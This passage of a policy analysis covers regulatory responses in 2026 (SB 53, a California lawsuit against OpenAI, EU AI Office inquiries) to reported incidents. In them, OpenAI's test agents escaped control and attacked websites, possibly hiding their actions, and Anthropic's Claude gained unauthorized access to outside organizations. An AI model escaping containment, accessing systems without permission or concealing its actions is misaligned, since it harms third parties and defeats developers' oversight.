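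According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because nobody had died or been injured and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is open to question. SB 53 also requires reports about some models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and it exempts deception only in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, so if the agents also hid their actions from the company, an official could argue that the exemption did not apply. But the state's Office of Emergency Services normally hears about an incident only if the developer first decides that it counts.

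Earlier California drafts and Europe's code would probably have led to a report of the hacks. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to disclose a failure of controls that made a critical harm more likely, and Europe's code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. Wiener called the gap in SB 53 a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), but he told KQED that he still considered the law strong and that the work was not finished.

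The public does not know how many incidents developers have reported, because those reports are confidential and state agencies' first reports under the law are not due until January 2027. A low number would be hard to interpret. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If, like the July attack, those episodes injured nobody, few if any would have met SB 53's definition of an incident.

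### The missing risk tiers

The clearest allegation that a developer broke its own framework came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. In May OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document SB 53 requires, in which it promised to assess each new model for four risks (cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to place the model in one of three tiers for each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the company had assigned no tiers in three later releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra.

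OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that policy's highest risk rating for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older policy includes no assessment for loss of control, the problem that had occurred in July.

If the allegation is correct, the maximum fine depends on how a court counts the violations. It could treat three releases without tiers as three violations, with fines of up to $3 million, or as 12, one for each missing tier, with fines of up to $12 million. OpenAI could also avoid future violations by deleting the tiers from its framework and publishing a reason. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that the choice of rules was "totally up to" the companies, provided they followed them.

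The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not publicly said whether he agrees with the Midas Project, and no fine under SB 53 is known. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. New York and Illinois copied much of SB 53, so his interpretation of a developer's duty to follow its own framework could influence how those states interpret it.

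### California turns to an older law

California Attorney General Bonta responded to the July attack by opening a formal investigation, serving a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, and suing the company in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws in its title, not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also accuses the company of thwarting the investigation by refusing to give details of the other incidents.

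The suit nevertheless seeks to enforce a company's own promises. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. A developer can therefore face a lawsuit over a promise in a voluntary policy that SB 53 may not reach. Rewriting the policy would protect the developer only from then on, because its earlier assurances would still have misled people when it made them.

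The civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its operating company. Counting each of 80 lost-control incidents as one violation gives $400,000. Counting each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face gives $88 million. A court may reject both methods and count misleading statements instead. Bonta also wants an order that would make OpenAI change how it tests models. If the order slows research, it could cost the company more than either sum.

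SB 53 would have been a poor basis for this case, since the company apparently had no duty to report the attack. Unfair competition and nuisance claims let the state challenge the testing itself, without waiting for an injury. But they are slower and less predictable, because a judge has to decide what counted as adequate care in testing a model that could hack. Critics of SB 1047 had objected to leaving that kind of question to the courts.

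According to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to "single out" one company over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the police in Philadelphia.

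Newsom also began to restore some of what California had given up. On 18 September, two years after vetoing a stricter bill, he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He signed the state's new audit laws that month, and in November his office announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards. The agencies can go only as far as existing statutes allow, so a ban on dangerous releases or a higher maximum fine would probably need another bill.

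### Brussels asks questions

The AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. The maximum fine is generally 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, that is €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

The office first used its new powers in October, when it sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

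By November, the Commission was also asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions go well beyond what SB 53 requires developers to tell California without a subpoena.

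On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after the office gained its powers, it had fined no frontier developer.

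Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing models when the agents escaped. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The case for coverage is stronger for a model sold in Europe, because its developer has to assess and mitigate its risks, and its behavior in a test is evidence of those risks. The exemption is harder to dispute for a model that nobody outside the company could use. OpenAI traced the July attack to a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released.

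If the exemption covers such tests, the AI Act has a large gap in an area that SB 53 is meant to cover more fully. But the summaries of internal risk that California requires are confidential, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's summaries contained any warning before July.

Three European nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders in an open letter to enforce the frontier rules fully. They wanted the Commission to follow its questions with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal of a model from the market. According to Uuk's summary, they also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including how much computing a developer has used. Anthropic's disclosure ten days after the newsletter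 appeared makes that request look more urgent, because outsiders had been overestimating the company's figures.

### Whether competitiveness held regulators back

Neither regulator has publicly cited competitiveness as a reason to be lenient with a frontier developer. Bonta instead blamed the July attack on a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He said that California valued innovation but demanded "innovation that follows the law". Brussels has also warned that fierce competition pushed powerful models onto the market without enough safety testing, according to a Financial Times report cited by Uuk.

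Regulators may have held back without saying so, which is harder to rule out. Bonta has not said why his complaint relies on older laws, but fear of driving developers away would be a strange reason, since he is suing one of the largest. In Brussels, Trump's threat of tariffs over digital rules might have made officials cautious, but they had been able to impose fines for only four months, faced a real dispute about the research exemption, and were reportedly about to open formal cases.

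The European cases are also an easy test of the Commission's willingness to enforce the rules in one respect, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American. A fine would not directly weaken a European developer, and the open letter argued that enforcement would benefit European companies. A case against France's Mistral, whose chief executive had joined the call to delay the Act, would be a better test of whether the Commission will enforce these rules when doing so could hurt a European company.
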